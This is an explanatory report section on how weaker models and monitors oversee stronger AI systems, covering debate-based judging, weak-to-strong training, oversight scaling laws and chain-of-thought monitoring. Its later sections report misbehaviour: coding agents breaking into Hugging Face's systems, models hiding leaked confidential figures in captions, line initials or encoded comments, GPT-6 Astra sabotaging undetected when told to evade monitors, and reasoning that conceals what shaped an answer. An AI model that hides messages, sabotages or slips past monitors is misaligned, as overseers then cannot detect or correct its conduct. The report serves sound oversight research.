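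Small size alone does not make a judge impartial. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. But all these judges were general models with instructions, and neither study tested a dedicated checker. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that the mistakes of a probe and a classifier were less similar than those of two classifiers, probably because the probe reads activations instead of text.

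Independence can also cost accuracy. Compare two checkers for an assistant that is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions:

| | Checker's own error rate | Correlation with the assistant | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, similar model | 10% | 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| Small, different model | 20% | 0.2 | 44% | 17% |

The small model catches more of the assistant's errors, but it is wrong twice as often and raises more than three times as many false alarms. An operator could prefer either model, depending on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would do.

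These correlations are invented, so an operator has to measure the real effect. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend estimating a judge's error rates separately for each model it judges, using answers that people have labelled. The airline could have an unrelated assistant answer the same questions from the same pages, then compare how often the checker misses each assistant's errors. If it misses 30% of the errors by the airline's assistant and 10% of those by the unrelated one, the checker and the airline's assistant probably share blind spots. The airline would need to repeat the measurement when it replaces the assistant.

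### Judges that hear arguments

Research on how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system goes by the name of scalable oversight. One large experiment comes from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The strong model was Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and, for comparison, Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On nine sets of questions with two possible answers, the judges worked in three ways:

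- **Direct answering.** The judge answers alone.
- **Consultancy.** One strong model argues for an answer, and the judge questions it before deciding.
- **Debate.** Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one.

In some tasks, the answer was in an article that only the strong models could read. They could quote from it, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. With debate, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate than when it guessed without the article. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. For grounded fact-checking, this suggests giving even a weak checker the full source instead of the assistant's account of it.

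On tasks without an article, such as mathematics and logic, debate was better than consultancy but had little advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate as a judge, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues normally told the strong model, called the consultant, which answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. They also looked at cases where the consultant argued for its own choice of answer, which is closer to how an assistant behaves. It chose correctly in 84% of the tasks without an article or images, so a judge that always agreed with it would have been 84% accurate on those tasks while catching none of its errors. The actual judges usually agreed with the consultant, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong.

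Debate worked better in these cases. When an opponent pointed out problems, the judges caught far more of the strong model's wrong choices, though they also rejected a few more of its right ones. An operator could try something similar by having a second model argue against each reply, which would require at least one more call to a strong model.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most checking in practice resembles consultancy, because a person sees one model's answer and has to decide whether to accept it. Its survey of earlier experiments found that many of the human judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

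Two common ways of improving a general model did not help the judges. Solved examples made no significant difference, though such examples had improved almost every general model in Seo and colleagues' fact-checking tests. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better arguments from the stronger models. They also suggest that judges might gain more from debates after training on them, but they did not test this. Such training would turn the judge into a dedicated checker.

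Later work estimated how fast oversight fails as the gap grows. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game between two players with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. These are the estimated chances that oversight succeeds across a gap of that size:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
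|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game in which some players lie about their role | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In the last two games, the weaker overseer does about as well as the weaker player in a chess game, so overseeing seems to be no easier than playing the other side. The overseer does much better in debate, but oversight still fails almost half the time. The estimated success rates come from curves fitted to the games, and they fall as the overseen systems become stronger.

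### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A weak model can also supervise a strong one by labelling its training data, which is the reverse of distillation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced this experiment. A small model trained for a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from those labels. The experiment tests whether the larger model ends up better than its teacher.

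Goel and colleagues repeated it with four small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three larger ones of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before this training | 75.1% |
| Small model trained for the task | 79.2% |
| Large model trained on the small model's labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

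The large model outperformed its teacher because it did not copy all of the teacher's mistakes. It correctly answered 72% of the test questions that the teacher got wrong but a large model trained on correct labels got right. It also learned from the teacher, correctly answering 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but the model trained on correct labels got wrong. The gains were largest where the large model and its teacher had made different mistakes beforehand, so similarity is a disadvantage here too.

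The small models were "weak" mainly in size, since on average they were more accurate than the large models were before training. These averages are therefore a poor guide to cases where the supervisor knows less about the task than the model it supervises. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the method needs a weak model that is well calibrated and accurate on new data. It also concludes that training the strong model for too long makes it fit the weak model's mistakes. More generally, a model trained to pass a checker can learn to do so without being right.

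Little of this evidence concerns dedicated checkers:

| Work | Overseer | Dedicated to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | the best model of each developer, used as an answer key | no |
| Goel and colleagues, judging | nine general models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | no |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and two Gemini models | no |
| Goel and colleagues, training | four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | yes, but they only supplied training labels |

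*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have given examples in which feedback from small specialised verifiers improved a strong model in some respect. These examples do not show what share of the strong model's errors the verifiers catch.

### Reading another model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs that the first is cheating or otherwise misbehaving. OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. For instance, a small checker that sees only a finished program has to find the flaw itself, while the chain of thought may state outright that the program was written only to look like it works.

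Most of the models that do this reading are large general ones. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) described a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reviewed the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's own coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI extended this monitoring after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The goal, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), is to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Earlier monitoring focused on coding agents and left out much of the research work. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Because OpenAI had already studied this incident, the claim is weak evidence of how the monitor would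 perform on unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new cascade system in which small classifiers first read the model's activations at every token. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the actions and the order of events. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

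OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. Anthropic's cascade for detecting dangerous requests adds about 1%. The two systems do different jobs, and OpenAI's figure varies a lot between workloads, but investigating long sessions of tool use clearly takes much more compute than classifying single exchanges.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

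OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence comes from tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took or predict whether its code cheats.

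OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an older general model from the same developer, monitored Astra. Sol read Astra's reasoning alone, its actions and final outputs alone, or everything. It generally did much better with the reasoning than without it. Results were worse for Astra than for Sol's own work when the monitor read the reasoning alone or everything, but better when it read only the actions and final outputs.

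Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more of its chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, though it remained in two tests. In one, about patients' opinions in health questions, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave other grounds that sounded independent of that information.

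The better result on actions is partly misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in places such as captions and the first letters of lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures badly. The monitor also made mistakes, such as flagging harmless reasoning in which Sol mentioned temporary workarounds.

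In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which reasoning models almost always failed to deliberately shape their reasoning. OpenAI considered this failure a good sign. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was better at shaping its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when told to evade monitoring.

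OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If automated monitors raised those flags, the drop could instead mean that the monitors missed more. A monitor whose recall fell from 80% to 40% would raise half as many correct flags even if Astra behaved no better than Sol. The number of flags alone therefore can't establish that Astra behaves better, though OpenAI's other tests support that claim.

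Training can make a model's reasoning less informative if the model scores better when its reasoning looks good. OpenAI found that this could have happened by accident, because the models that graded some of its training runs had seen the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed OpenAI's evidence that the mistake had not made its models harder to monitor through their reasoning. The outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

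In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere called the ability to monitor reasoning new and fragile, according to TNW (2026). After Astra's release, reports suggested that OpenAI might have limited the visibility of Astra's outputs to make it more capable, which OpenAI has not confirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting.

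A company that rents an assistant can read the assistant's reasoning only if the provider shows it. Otherwise, the company's checker has only the replies and actions, and in OpenAI's tests even a large general model did substantially worse without the reasoning.
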